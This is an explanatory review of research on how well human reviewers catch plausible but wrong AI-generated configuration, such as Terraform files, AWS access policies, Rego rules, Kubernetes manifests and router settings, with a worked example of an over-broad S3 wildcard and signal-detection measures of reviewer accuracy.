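# How well human reviewers detect plausible but wrong AI-written configuration

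## What AI-written configuration is and what a reviewer must decide

Configuration is text that controls how existing software or infrastructure behaves. Examples include access rules, router settings and lists of the servers a company wants its cloud provider to run. Engineers wrote nearly all of it themselves until large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, became able to draft it from a request in plain English. In many organisations a person still reviews the draft before it takes effect. Mistakes are hard to catch when the software accepts the draft and it resembles what someone asked for but does something else.

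### Four kinds of configuration

Terraform, a widely used tool from HashiCorp, manages cloud resources such as servers, networks and permissions. An engineer lists in files the resources that should exist, and Terraform creates, changes or deletes resources until the cloud account matches the files. This is usually called infrastructure as code. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CloudFormation, Amazon's tool of the same type. A few lines declare a subscription to notifications, with one property for the address and another that sets the delivery method to email.

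Access policies state who may do what to which resource. In Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), a policy consists of statements. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) break a statement into five parts: the principal (the user or program making the request), the effect (Allow or Deny), the action, the resource, and an optional condition. AWS refuses requests by default and grants one only if some statement allows it and no statement denies it.

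Kubernetes is software that runs containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need, across a group of machines. Its configuration files, called manifests, specify which containers should run, how many copies of each, how much memory they get, and which ports they open.

Router settings determine which routes a device announces to its neighbours and which traffic it drops. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents in network operations, point out that even when the new settings are good, a network can break temporarily during the change from the old ones.

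### How configuration differs from program code

Configuration is mostly declarative, which means it describes an end state and leaves the steps to a tool, whereas a program gives the steps. A reader therefore cannot follow it line by line like a calculation, and has to know what the tool or the cloud provider will do with each line. Appearance is also a poor guide to function. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) note in *IaC Generation with LLMs* that two configurations with different text can be functionally equivalent. Nearly identical configurations can also behave differently, since one extra character can change who can read which data.

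Programmers rely on unit tests, small programs that call a piece of code with known inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. Nekrasov and colleagues write that running test cases often cannot establish whether declarative configuration is correct. Programmers can write a separate check of whether the configuration does what it was supposed to do, but such checks are hard to get right. The researchers reviewed IaC-Eval, a benchmark of 458 Terraform tasks with such a check for each task, and had to repair 117 checks that contained errors or rejected valid solutions.

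Running a system reveals only some of the faults in its configuration. Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, had a leading language model write configuration for three multi-service applications in Docker Compose, a simpler relative of Kubernetes manifests. All three applications worked when the researchers tested them with end-to-end requests, one of them after a version fix. But the model had consistently left out network segmentation, the barriers that stop one service from reaching another. An application can run without these barriers, so testing whether it runs will not reveal that they are missing.

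The effect of configuration also depends on what else is in place. An Allow rule does nothing where another rule denies the same request. A pattern that matches buckets by name prefix covers every bucket with that prefix, including any created later.

### One change from request to application

In this constructed example, a company called Acme keeps files in S3, the AWS storage service, in named containers called buckets. Two buckets in the same account are `acme-reports` and `acme-reports-payroll`. An engineer asks an AI assistant to "let the reporting job read files in the bucket acme-reports". At this point a reviewer has only the request, usually in a ticket or in the description of a pull request, a proposed change awaiting review before it is merged.

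The assistant then generates a policy for the reporting job's identity, inside a Terraform file. Its core is this:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "s3:GetObject",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-reports*/*"
```

The long string is an Amazon Resource Name (ARN), the standard identifier for resources on AWS. The reviewer sees these lines as a diff, with the added text marked.

The next step is technical validation, in which automated checks confirm that the configuration parses, fits the provider's schema and can be planned. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), most validation failures by Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 came from references to undeclared resources, which a validator reports immediately. For access policies, AWS's *IAM policy validation* lists what the automatic check covers, which is syntax and grammar, the format of ARNs, and the names of actions and condition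 keys. The Acme policy passes all of these checks because `s3:GetObject` is a real action and an ARN may contain asterisks. The reviewer sees a green tick, but it shows less than it seems to. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 42.7% of templates with correct syntax failed to deploy, and a template that deploys can still do the wrong thing.

Terraform now produces a plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the system, compares the configuration with it, and proposes actions to make them match. For Acme, the plan would show one policy to add and nothing to destroy, followed by the policy's text. The reviewer would see the same line that is already in the diff, without a list of the buckets that the pattern covers. Plans also go stale when other people change the same system in the meantime, and HashiCorp tells users to check the final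 plan again before they apply it.

A person then approves or refuses the draft. Bilal and colleagues separate the power to propose a change from the power to carry it out, so an AI agent may draft a configuration without authority to apply it. Under that arrangement, the draft takes effect only if a reviewer approves it, and the reviewer bases that decision on the request, the diff, the validation result and the plan.

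After the reviewer approves the change, Terraform applies it, and the reporting job starts, finds its files and finishes. Bilal and colleagues also discuss staged rollout (trying a change on a small part of the system first) and rollback (returning to the previous state), but both depend on a visible sign of trouble, and an overly broad permission produces none.

### Why the Acme policy is wrong

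The fault is the first asterisk. AWS's *How Amazon S3 works with IAM* says that an asterisk in an ARN stands for zero or more characters. It can stand for nothing, so the pattern matches `acme-reports` and the job works, but it can also stand for `-payroll`, so the pattern matches the payroll bucket too. The correct line is `arn:aws:s3:::acme-reports/*`, without the first asterisk. The slash in the faulty line doesn't limit the match, because an asterisk can match slashes as well, according to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*.

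The rest of the line looks right. It has the right bucket name and a read-only action, and it ends in the `/*` that AWS's own examples use for "all files in this bucket". Patterns that span several buckets are also legitimate, and AWS documents one. The harm is limited because `s3:GetObject` lets the job fetch a file by name but not list a bucket's contents. A Deny rule on the payroll bucket would block the access entirely. But the policy still grants access to more than the one bucket the engineer asked for.

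Vatsa and colleagues note that a language model asked to give developers read access to project files might write a policy for `project-*` when the right resource is `project-data/*`. They call this semantic drift, and add that people who write policies by hand have just as much trouble confirming what the policies permit.

Nekrasov and colleagues call this sort of fault an intent error, meaning that the configuration is technically valid but does not meet the user's requirements. More than a quarter of the valid configurations that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote for them failed in this way. Intent errors include requesting too little, choosing the wrong resource and granting too much.

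The reviewer must decide whether the change does what the request asked and whether it does anything more. At Acme, the reviewer can answer the first question from the diff. The second depends on the existence of a bucket called `acme-reports-payroll`, which the pull request never mentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates whether the cues to a problem are accessible to the overseer from whether the overseer can detect them. An attentive reviewer who has never heard of the payroll bucket will miss the problem because the cue isn't accessible. Telling that reviewer to pay attention won't help, but a check that works out which buckets the rule opens would.

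### The four outcomes of a review

A change is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either flags it or accepts it.

| | Reviewer flags the change | Reviewer accepts the change |
|---|---|---|
| **The change is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **The change is correct** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, which some authors call the detection rate, is the share of wrong changes that the reviewer flags (hits divided by hits plus misses). The false alarm rate is the share of correct changes that the reviewer flags (false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct acceptances). Both terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI output.

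*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an experiment with program code, uses the term "over-compliance" for a miss, where a reviewer accepts an incorrect revision, and "under-compliance" for rejecting a correct one.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The European Union's AI Act expects human overseers to stay aware of this tendency and, as Langer, Lazar and Baum report, treats it as overtrust in AI outputs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives an everyday example in which an AI agent links a small change to the wrong ticket. The link looks authoritative, the change's author approves it without reading it, and every later stage of the review works from the wrong request. Automation bias leads to over-compliance, but that outcome alone does not prove automation bias. The Acme reviewer,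 for example, may have read every character. Telling the two apart requires a comparison, for instance between reviewers who get the same faulty change with and without an AI's recommendation.

### Why a hit rate needs a false alarm rate beside it

A reviewer who rejects every configuration has a hit rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%, so the hit rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer can tell wrong configurations from correct ones.

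Real hit rates and false alarm rates are less extreme. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports a study in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, lines of code that state what must be true at a given point in a program. They accurately judged 49% of the incorrect assertions (the hit rate) and 74% of the correct ones, a false alarm rate of 26%. They were about equally confident in their judgments of correct and incorrect assertions. The study tested code, not configuration.

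Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well someone tells wrong from right, written *d′*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, uses it to score the checking of AI-assisted work:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

*H* is the hit rate and *FA* the false alarm rate. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who flags changes at random scores 0. A reviewer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms scores about 2. The programmers' two rates give a rough score of 0.6, since the calculation treats 86 people as a single reader.

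Suppose someone warns these readers to be more suspicious, and their hit rate rises to 80%. If their ability to tell wrong from right has not changed, the formula gives a false alarm rate of about 59%. In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 changes, 20 of them wrong, the readers would catch about 10 wrong changes before the warning and wrongly flag about 255 correct ones. Afterward, they would catch 16 and wrongly flag nearly 580. A manager who counted only hits would see a large improvement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that scoring tests only on hits likewise rewards suspicion, so a fair test also includes true statements that look surprising.

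Whether six more catches are worth some 320 more false alarms depends on what each mistake costs, and the same paper gives the rule for the best threshold:

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_{H} + C_{M}}$$

The reviewer should flag a change when the evidence is more than *β\** times as likely to appear with a wrong change as with a correct one. This threshold is the product of two fractions. The first is the odds that a change is correct, which are 49 to 1 in the invented queue. The second is the value of a correct acceptance plus the harm of a false alarm, divided by the value of a hit plus the harm of a miss. If the stakes on both sides are equal, the threshold is 49, and the reviewer should ignore mild doubts. If catching a wrong change matters 49 times as much as letting a correct one through, the threshold falls to 1, and any evidence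 that favours "wrong" is enough to flag the change. A query about the Acme policy takes a few minutes and perhaps causes some irritation, while a miss opens the payroll files. A reviewer can require much stronger evidence before flagging a change to the label on a test server.

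## Identifying the errors that syntax checks let through

In the invented queue, 20 of the 1,000 changes (2%) were wrong. The share was much higher in experiments with AI-written Terraform, where often between a fifth and a quarter of the files that passed technical validation were wrong. All the evidence in this section concerns configuration that AI models wrote or repaired, not program code.

### Terraform that is valid but wrong

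Nekrasov and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt the 458 tasks in IaC-Eval. Of the resulting files, 288 failed technical validation and 170 passed. Of the 170 that passed, 46 (27%) failed the intent check, a separate test that the benchmark provides for each task.

The faults at the two stages have little in common. The 288 rejected files produced 774 errors, and 94.5% of them were violations of the provider's schema, which defines the resource types and settings that Terraform's AWS plugin accepts. The most common error, with 326 cases, was a setting that the resource does not have. The researchers searched the plugin's change history and found that only 17 of these were old settings that AWS had since retired. GPT-4o had apparently made up the rest. A validator catches every invented setting name because it has the complete list of real ones.

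No such list exists for what a user wanted, so the researchers compared the failed files with the requests by hand. They coded 42 intent errors:

| Intent error | Number |
|---|---|
| A resource that does not match the request | 14 |
| A necessary resource missing | 12 |
| An outdated or deprecated resource | 10 |
| The right resource with wrong settings | 6 |

One request in the first group was for "a serverless MSK cluster with 3 broker nodes". MSK is Amazon's service for streaming data, and its serverless version manages capacity automatically. GPT-4o wrote `aws_msk_cluster`, the ordinary version, instead of `aws_msk_serverless_cluster`. Both are real resource types, so a reader who doesn't know that the second exists has no reason to question the first. The request was also muddled, since users choose the number of broker nodes only for an ordinary cluster.

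The request often implied the missing resources without naming them. Outdated resources pass syntax checks because the plugin's developers give warning before removing anything, and a deprecated resource stays valid until the next major version.

Wrong settings were the rarest kind, and the paper's example of one is doubtful. GPT-4o was asked for a web server environment in Elastic Beanstalk, an AWS hosting service, and left out the line `tier="WebServer"`. Terraform defaults to that value, so the omission was probably harmless. The 46 failures may include similar cases.

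GPT-4o worked from memory in this test, and the researchers then added passages from the Terraform documentation to each request. With their best method, 380 of 457 files (83.2%) passed technical validation, and 286 (62.6%) also passed the intent check. The other 94 valid files, 24.7% of those that passed validation, were still wrong. The paper's abstract gives 75.3% as the rate of technical success, but the results show that this is the share of valid files that also passed the intent check. The paper also gives an overall success rate of 60.4% in one place, but that figure is for a different method.

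A reviewer sees only the valid files. Documentation would roughly double the number of wrong files the reviewer receives, from 46 out of 170 to 94 out of 380. Across all six set-ups, the share of valid files that passed the intent check stayed between 72.8% and 75.3%.

These rates also affect how suspicious a reviewer should be. If 2% of valid changes are wrong, and missing an error is as bad as flagging a correct change, a reviewer should flag a change only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to appear in a wrong change as in a correct one. If a quarter are wrong, that threshold falls to 3. A real queue probably contains fewer errors than a benchmark, because engineers fix or discard some drafts before submitting them.

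### What newer models get wrong

Grynets and colleagues note in their summary of earlier benchmarks that syntax is no longer the main obstacle for leading models. Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4 on 186 tasks from an updated version of the same benchmark. GPT-5.4 got 144 files through validation and planning, and GPT-4o got 95 through. Of those files, 28 from GPT-5.4 and 18 from GPT-4o failed the intent check, about 19% for each model. Jouini uses the term "failure promotion" for cases where a file that would once have failed early now gets far enough to fail at the last stage.

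Automatic retries have a similar effect. When Jouini returned error messages to GPT-4o and let it retry up to three times, validation failures fell from 27 to 8 and planning failures from 19 to 7, but intent failures rose from 9 to 14 because more files reached the intent check.

The share of valid files that are wrong varies, however. Before those retries, GPT-4o could already look up documentation while it worked, and only 9 of its 140 valid files (6%) failed the intent check. That is far better than Nekrasov and colleagues achieved with the same model. Their system gave the model one batch of passages in advance, whereas Jouini's let it search as questions came up. The tasks and checks also differed, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the improvement came from searching.

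In a further test, Jouini put the text of the intent check itself into the prompt. The 14 remaining intent failures fell to 3, and Jouini concludes that 79% of the 14 came from missing information, not from a lack of ability. The test is generous, since the model could read what the check would look for, but it suggests that many intent errors involve requirements that someone had in mind and left out of the request. A reviewer who has only the request is missing the same information.

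### Insecure settings in valid files

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* covers a different kind of fault, settings that work but leave a system exposed. The researchers worded 17 requests for storage, encryption keys and private networks in six ways each and ran each wording five times, which gave 510 files per model. They tested Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four smaller open models.

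Terraform caught many of the faults. Between 15% and 21% of the three leading models' files failed validation, and Gemini's often failed because they used syntax that the AWS plugin no longer accepts. Of the files that passed validation, 12% to 27% then failed at planning. Most planning failures across the seven models (346 of 413) occurred because the model declared a variable without giving it a value. None of these files would reach a reviewer as a finished proposal.

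The researchers then ran two security scanners, Trivy and Checkov, on the valid files. A scanner compares a configuration with a catalogue of known bad settings, such as unencrypted storage. When the request did not mention security, almost nothing passed. In the set of scenarios that the study compared, Trivy accepted four files from Claude, five from Gemini and two from GPT-5.4, and Checkov accepted none. The most detailed prompts named the scanners' rules and the settings they require, with these results:

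| Model | Valid files compared | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 134 | 124 (92.5%) | 31 (23.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 106 | 84 (79.2%) | 2 (1.9%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 146 | 24 (16.4%) | 2 (1.4%) |

GPT-5.4 had the highest validation rate of the three but the worst security results. It passed Trivy more often with general security advice (51 passes) than with the detailed rules (24). The researchers attribute the drop to the more complicated encryption key and log setups that the model built when given the detailed rules.

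A scanner finding is not always an intent error. Under the detailed prompts, the two most frequent Checkov findings were storage buckets without event notifications and buckets without a copy in a second region. Someone who wants a bucket for temporary files may need neither, but the file would still fail, because Checkov "passes" only files that break no rules. Other findings matter more, such as those on network tasks, where the models regularly left out flow logs, which record traffic, and restrictions on the default security group, which controls what may connect. Leaving out such a setting was an intent error if the prompt asked for it; otherwise, the reviewer has to decide what the requester would have wanted.

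### Access rules that compile

Missing lines are especially harmful in access rules. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, studied rules in Rego, the language of the program Open Policy Agent (OPA). An application describes a request to OPA (who wants to do what to which record), and OPA evaluates the rules and returns a decision. The researchers identify four faults that neither a compiler nor a syntax check can detect. The examples here are invented but follow the paper's notation.

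One fault is a missing deny rule. Asked to express "Nurses may not change prescriptions", a model may write only this:

```
default allow := false
```

The policy needed a rule beginning `deny if` to override any permission that nurses get from elsewhere. Without one, nurses can edit prescriptions if another rule lets all clinical staff do so. The policy still looks strict, and by itself it refuses every request that no other rule allows.

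A model may also drop a condition. The policy "Managers may approve expenses for their team" becomes:

```
allow if {
  input.subject.role == "manager"
  input.action == "approve_expense"
}
```

Both conditions are correct, but the configuration lacks a third that compares the manager's team with the team on the expense claim. As a result, any manager can approve any claim.

Sometimes the rule names a role where the policy named a person. "The assigned nurse may read the record" turns into a rule for nurses in general:

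```
allow if {
  input.subject.role == "nurse"
  input.action == "read_record"
}
```

The last fault is the absence of the very line that was insufficient in the first example:

```
allow if input.subject.role == "admin"
```

Without `default allow := false`, OPA returns no value instead of `false` for anyone who is not an administrator. Some applications treat a missing value as a refusal, and others might let the request through. This depends on the application's code, so a reviewer can't tell from the rule alone.

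To see how often such faults occur, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy gave a Claude model 372 access statements with one plain prompt. They examined the 77 statements for which both this method and their own system produced rules. With the plain prompt, the model got 5 of 8 deny rules wrong. It also omitted the ownership condition, as in "their own records", from 3 of 5 rules and a status condition, as in "pending orders", from 4 of 9. These counts show that the faults happen, but they are too small to give more than a rough idea of how often.

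Their own system first separates a text into single statements and extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from each. It compares these with a list of names that the organisation uses, then has the model write the rule. If the original statement contains a phrase such as "their own" but the rule has no ownership condition, the system sends the rule back. Finally, it generates test requests that the rule should allow or refuse. On the same small sets, this system got 7 of 8 deny rules right and included every ownership and status condition.

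The system produced correct rules for 50.3% of the 372 statements, against 15.3% for the plain prompt. Most of that gap comes from the 295 statements for which the plain prompt returned no rule, leaving a reviewer nothing to judge. On the 77 statements that both methods attempted, the system scored 90.9% and the plain prompt 74.0%, a smaller but still useful gain.

"Correct" here means a rule compiled, met style rules and passed the generated tests. The system builds those tests from the same extracted parts as the rule, so if it misreads the statement, the rule and the tests can share the mistake. It also adjusts some test requests to satisfy the conditions in the finished rule. The researchers acknowledge this risk and plan to separate the two steps. For now, a pass shows a rule agrees with the system's reading of the policy, so the reviewer still has to compare that reading with the original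 sentence.

An earlier experiment found similar trouble with AWS policies. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, had a software engineer describe 47 existing policies in loose everyday language and asked GPT-4, now an old model, to recreate them. They computed which requests each version would allow. Most of the new policies allowed some requests that the original denied and denied some that it allowed, and on inspection they were too broad. When the engineer restated the same policies in a strict notation, such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`, most of the results were much closer to the originals, so some of the excess came from the vague descriptions, which more than one policy could satisfy.

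### Kubernetes manifests and router settings

The Kubernetes results from 2026 mostly measure valid structure and scanner findings, which makes the models look good. In *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus repaired all 20 faulty manifests in the test. The researchers found Terraform faults harder to repair, partly because they more often involve several interdependent resources. *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* (2026) describes a specially trained model whose new manifests passed 91.5% of the time. Its remaining errors were mostly misplaced or missing fields, which validation catches.

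In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026) ran a much larger test, with 13,495 known faults in 10,000 files. GPT-5.4 corrected 90.62% of the faults when the prompt named and described them, but it introduced 392 new ones. Adding a tool that forces each file to fit the official schema raised the success rate to 98.60% and cut the new faults to 79. The tool deletes invalid sections and fills in missing fields with default values. A file could therefore pass every scanner after losing something the application needed, and the researchers caution that their checks do not guarantee correct behaviour. None of these three studies measured how often a new, valid manifest does something other than what the user asked.

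Router studies come closer to that question because they examine what the network does. In *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, Politis (2026) asked three free chatbots to configure a network of six routers in two groups of three. Routers within each group were to exchange routes using the OSPF protocol, and one border router in each group was to exchange routes with the other group using BGP. Politis pasted the chatbots' configurations into emulated routers and compared the routes each router learned with those from a working manual configuration.

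GPT-5.3's configuration worked completely. In Gemini 3 Flash's, the border routers passed their own group's routes from OSPF to BGP but did not pass the other group's routes from BGP into OSPF. As a result, the border routers could reach everything, but the four routers behind them lacked four of the six remote routes they needed. Someone who skims the file will see a command that passes routes between the protocols and may not notice that a second command is needed for the other direction. Mistral Medium 3 left out both commands, ran OSPF on the link meant for BGP, and used group numbers that didn't match the diagram. These results come from one small network and one prompt per model, so they illustrate kinds of error but can't be used to rank the models.

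Politis also lists several OSPF commands that have the same effect on a router with four interfaces. One covers exactly the four interfaces' addresses, and another covers every address that begins with 195. If someone later adds an interface whose address begins with 195, only the broader command will include it. The Acme policy has the same weakness as the broader command.

Repairs to large networks go wrong more often. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, broke working networks of 20 to 754 devices in 231 ways and asked nine models to fix them. They simulated each repaired network to see which destinations its routers could reach, and by which paths. In 25.5% of cases, the best model, GPT-5.2, restored the intended behaviour without breaking anything else. Its average fix score was 57.8%, so many of its repairs removed some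 symptoms and left others. The leading models also broke working connections.

In these networks, the planted faults changed on average 0.44% of the configuration's lines but 6.8% of the behaviours the researchers tracked. A reviewer who judges risk by the size of a diff will therefore misjudge many of these changes.

### Five kinds of error

The intent errors in these studies fall into five overlapping kinds. Benchmark counts probably understate the first kind, because a check for required resources will usually accept a file that also grants too much access. They probably also understate the last, because Nekrasov and colleagues ran their files against an emulated cloud, where a clash with a company's existing buckets or rules could not show up. To catch each kind, a reviewer needs different knowledge, which is often missing from the diff.

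| Kind of error | Examples | What a reviewer must know to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | A pattern that also matches the payroll bucket; a rule for all nurses instead of the assigned one | Everything that the pattern or role covers, now and later |
| Omitted | No deny rule; routes passed in one direction only; no traffic logs | What a complete configuration would contain |
| Wrong object | An ordinary MSK cluster in place of a serverless one | Which similar resource types exist and how they differ |
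| Outdated | A deprecated resource that still passes validation | What the provider currently recommends |
| Wrong for this environment | Group numbers that don't match the network's own | How the existing system is set up |

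## Estimating what a human reader will catch

A reviewer who knows everything needed to spot an error can still miss it. No published experiment appears to have measured how often this happens with AI-written configuration. Researchers have tested how well people understand access policies, but not how often they notice that an AI has written the wrong one. The available detection rates come from studies of program code, most of it written by people, and they need adjusting before anyone applies them to Terraform files or router settings.

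The closest available evidence comes from *Compared to What?* (2026), a security benchmark for AI-written infrastructure as code. Three practising cloud and security engineers independently scored the same sample of scenarios. They disagreed on some, so the benchmark limits its reliance on an AI judge. These scores measure agreement between experts rather than how often they catch errors, but if experts differ on whether a configuration is secure, an experimenter has to decide what counts as wrong before counting who noticed.

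People already rely on human review as the last safeguard. *TerraProbe* (2026), a framework for detecting AI-written Terraform repairs that only look like fixes, recommends human review of every repair that affects high-privilege resources, even if it passes all the automated checks. This is probably sensible, but nobody knows how many bad repairs reviewers would catch.

### Baselines from code with known faults

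Security researchers have produced several tests that use material with a known fault, which is needed to measure how often reviewers catch it. People, not AI, wrote all the code in these tests.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The change was about 140 lines long and contained one of two vulnerabilities, both with the same cause: the program used what someone typed without checking it. In one version, it pasted an employee number straight into a database command:

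```
"SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'"
```

An attacker who types part of a database command instead of a number can change what the database does. Textbooks teach this flaw, called SQL injection, with examples much like this one. In the other version, the program priced extra holiday by multiplying the number of days by a rate. It accepted negative numbers, so an employee who "bought" minus five days would receive money.

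The participants first reviewed the change without any mention of security. The researchers then told them that it contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Even then, 60 of the 146 participants (41%) never found it. The other 59% includes those who found it only after the warning, so the unprompted detection rate was lower.

Participants found SQL injection much more easily than the negative-number bug. Reviewers seem to recognise bad patterns they have seen before, but struggle when they have to imagine an input nobody has mentioned. Access policies contain both kinds of fault. A rule with `"Action": "*"`, which permits every action, is as notorious as SQL injection. The pattern `acme-reports*` is more like the negative-number bug, because the reader has to imagine a second bucket whose name also starts with `acme-reports`.

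The warning came with a second look at the code, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 150 participants to different instructions for a single review. The code contained an error message that revealed sensitive information and an encryption method that is no longer safe. Some participants received no special instructions, and others were asked to focus on security. The rest were also asked to focus on security but were given a checklist, either a general one based on guidance from OWASP, a web security foundation, or a short one tailored to the vulnerabilities in the change.

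The researchers report that a one-sentence instruction to focus on security made reviewers eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. That is a large effect whether the figure compares probabilities or odds. Taken literally, it compares probabilities, which means that at most one in eight reviewers without the instruction found a vulnerability, since a probability cannot exceed 100%. If it compares odds, as statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes usually do, the instruction would raise a detection rate from 20% to 67%, or from 50% to 89%.

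Neither checklist helped significantly, which is surprising for the tailored one because it nearly named the faults. But each group had fewer than 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Earlier results on checklists are also mixed. The paper cites one study in which students with a checklist found more issues and raised half as many false positives, and several others that found no difference.

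Every participant in both experiments received a change that contained a vulnerability, so a false alarm rate can't be calculated from the results. The instruction taught participants nothing about encryption, so it probably made them more suspicious, not just more perceptive.

Braz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which manual security review was not very effective. In one test, 30 hired developers searched a small web application for seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 183 students did five reviews each, and adding game elements to the review tool had no effect on quality.

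For AI-written code, the most useful baseline is still the 49% hit rate of the programmers who judged assertions, because we also know their false alarm rate (26%). They judged single lines and knew this was their only task. A reviewer with a long queue and other work has less favourable conditions.

### What complexity does, and what an AI label does

*Less is More* shows that reviewers' attention matters. That attention might depend on how complicated a change is and whether reviewers know that an AI wrote it. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* tested both factors with 385 participants, each of whom reviewed a set of code changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision. A revision was a small rewrite offered in reply to a reviewer's comment, of the kind people can apply with a single click on platforms such as GitHub.

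The researchers varied the complexity of the code (low or high) and the label on the revision (human or AI), and they controlled for whether the revision was correct. Different people saw different combinations. The researchers expected complex code to strain reviewers' attention and make them unsure, leading them to rely on quick judgments and the ready-made suggestion.

As predicted, participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, and the difference was statistically significant. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and the researchers found no sound evidence that the effect of complexity depended on the label. A manager can therefore expect reviewers to miss more errors in complex code, but cannot forecast how many more, because statistical significance does not indicate the size of an effect.

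The result for the label is also tentative. If the groups were equal in size and half the participants saw an incorrect revision, about 96 people would have judged a wrong revision labelled "AI" and another 96 a wrong one labelled "human". An experiment with groups of that size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points, such as 40% acceptance against 60%, but would usually miss a gap of 10. The label probably doesn't greatly change reviewers' decisions, but it could still have an effect that matters across thousands of changes.

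*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to study how 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. The code came from popular open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, so people had written all of it. The researchers added faults and poor style, then labelled some passages as written by CodeForgeAI, a fictional assistant. They labelled each passage for some participants and not for others, so any difference in reading came from the label rather than the code.

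Participants spent longer on the marked passages, by about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (33%) for a more awkward six-line passage. For very short or simple passages there was almost no difference. The researchers also measured how far the eye jumped between resting points, because short jumps suggest careful reading and long ones suggest skimming, and found no change. They conclude that the label made participants spend more time on the code but not read it more thoroughly, although many said in interviews that they had.

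This conclusion may be too pessimistic. The researchers did not score whether participants found the faults, and they cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace has checked it more, regardless of how far their eyes jump.

The mark also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. In interviews, 14 participants said they had used it. Some treated it as documentation, while others looked back and forth to check whether the code matched it. Part of the extra time may therefore have come from this comparison rather than from distrust of AI. One engineer described asking the author whether a discrepancy between the prompt and the code was intended. A reviewer would find an intent error in a configuration by asking the same question, which requires seeing the request.

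An earlier experiment did find better performance when people knew that the code came from an AI. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 participants, mostly students, three small Java projects with 12 known bugs in code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In a zoo program, for example, the code that creates a lion set the colour of its feathers. The researchers told only half the participants that Copilot had written the code. Of the other 14, 11 never realised that an AI had written it.

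The informed group repaired 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6%. The informed group did better on eight of the bugs, the same on three and worse on one. They also looked at the material for longer, an average of 254 seconds per task against 207, and rated their own effort higher. The researchers conclude that the informed group concentrated more on the prompts, which were in the comments. However, they report a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments for that group, which would suggest the reverse.

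### Why the label experiments disagree

The three experiments gave people different tasks. Tang and colleagues asked participants to make repairs and let them run the program, use a debugger and ask Copilot for help, so an informed participant who became more suspicious had many ways to improve the result. In the experiment with 385 people, participants chose whether to accept or reject, and Khojah and colleagues supplied no tests because they wanted to study reading.

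The mix of correct and faulty material matters even more. Every piece of code in Tang and colleagues' repair experiment was faulty, so suspicion could only help. When some revisions are correct, suspicion also adds false alarms, which can cancel out the extra faults caught in an overall score. A label that only made people warier would therefore look valuable in the repair experiment but could look useless in the one that included correct revisions.

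The experiment was also small. With 14 people in each group, the difference of 13 percentage points only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and several of the differences in behaviour met only a looser standard. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overstate it, because a smaller result would not have reached the threshold. The errors are also less typical of current models. Knowing that an AI wrote the code helps a reader who expects mistakes like giving a lion feathers, but current models make fewer of them.

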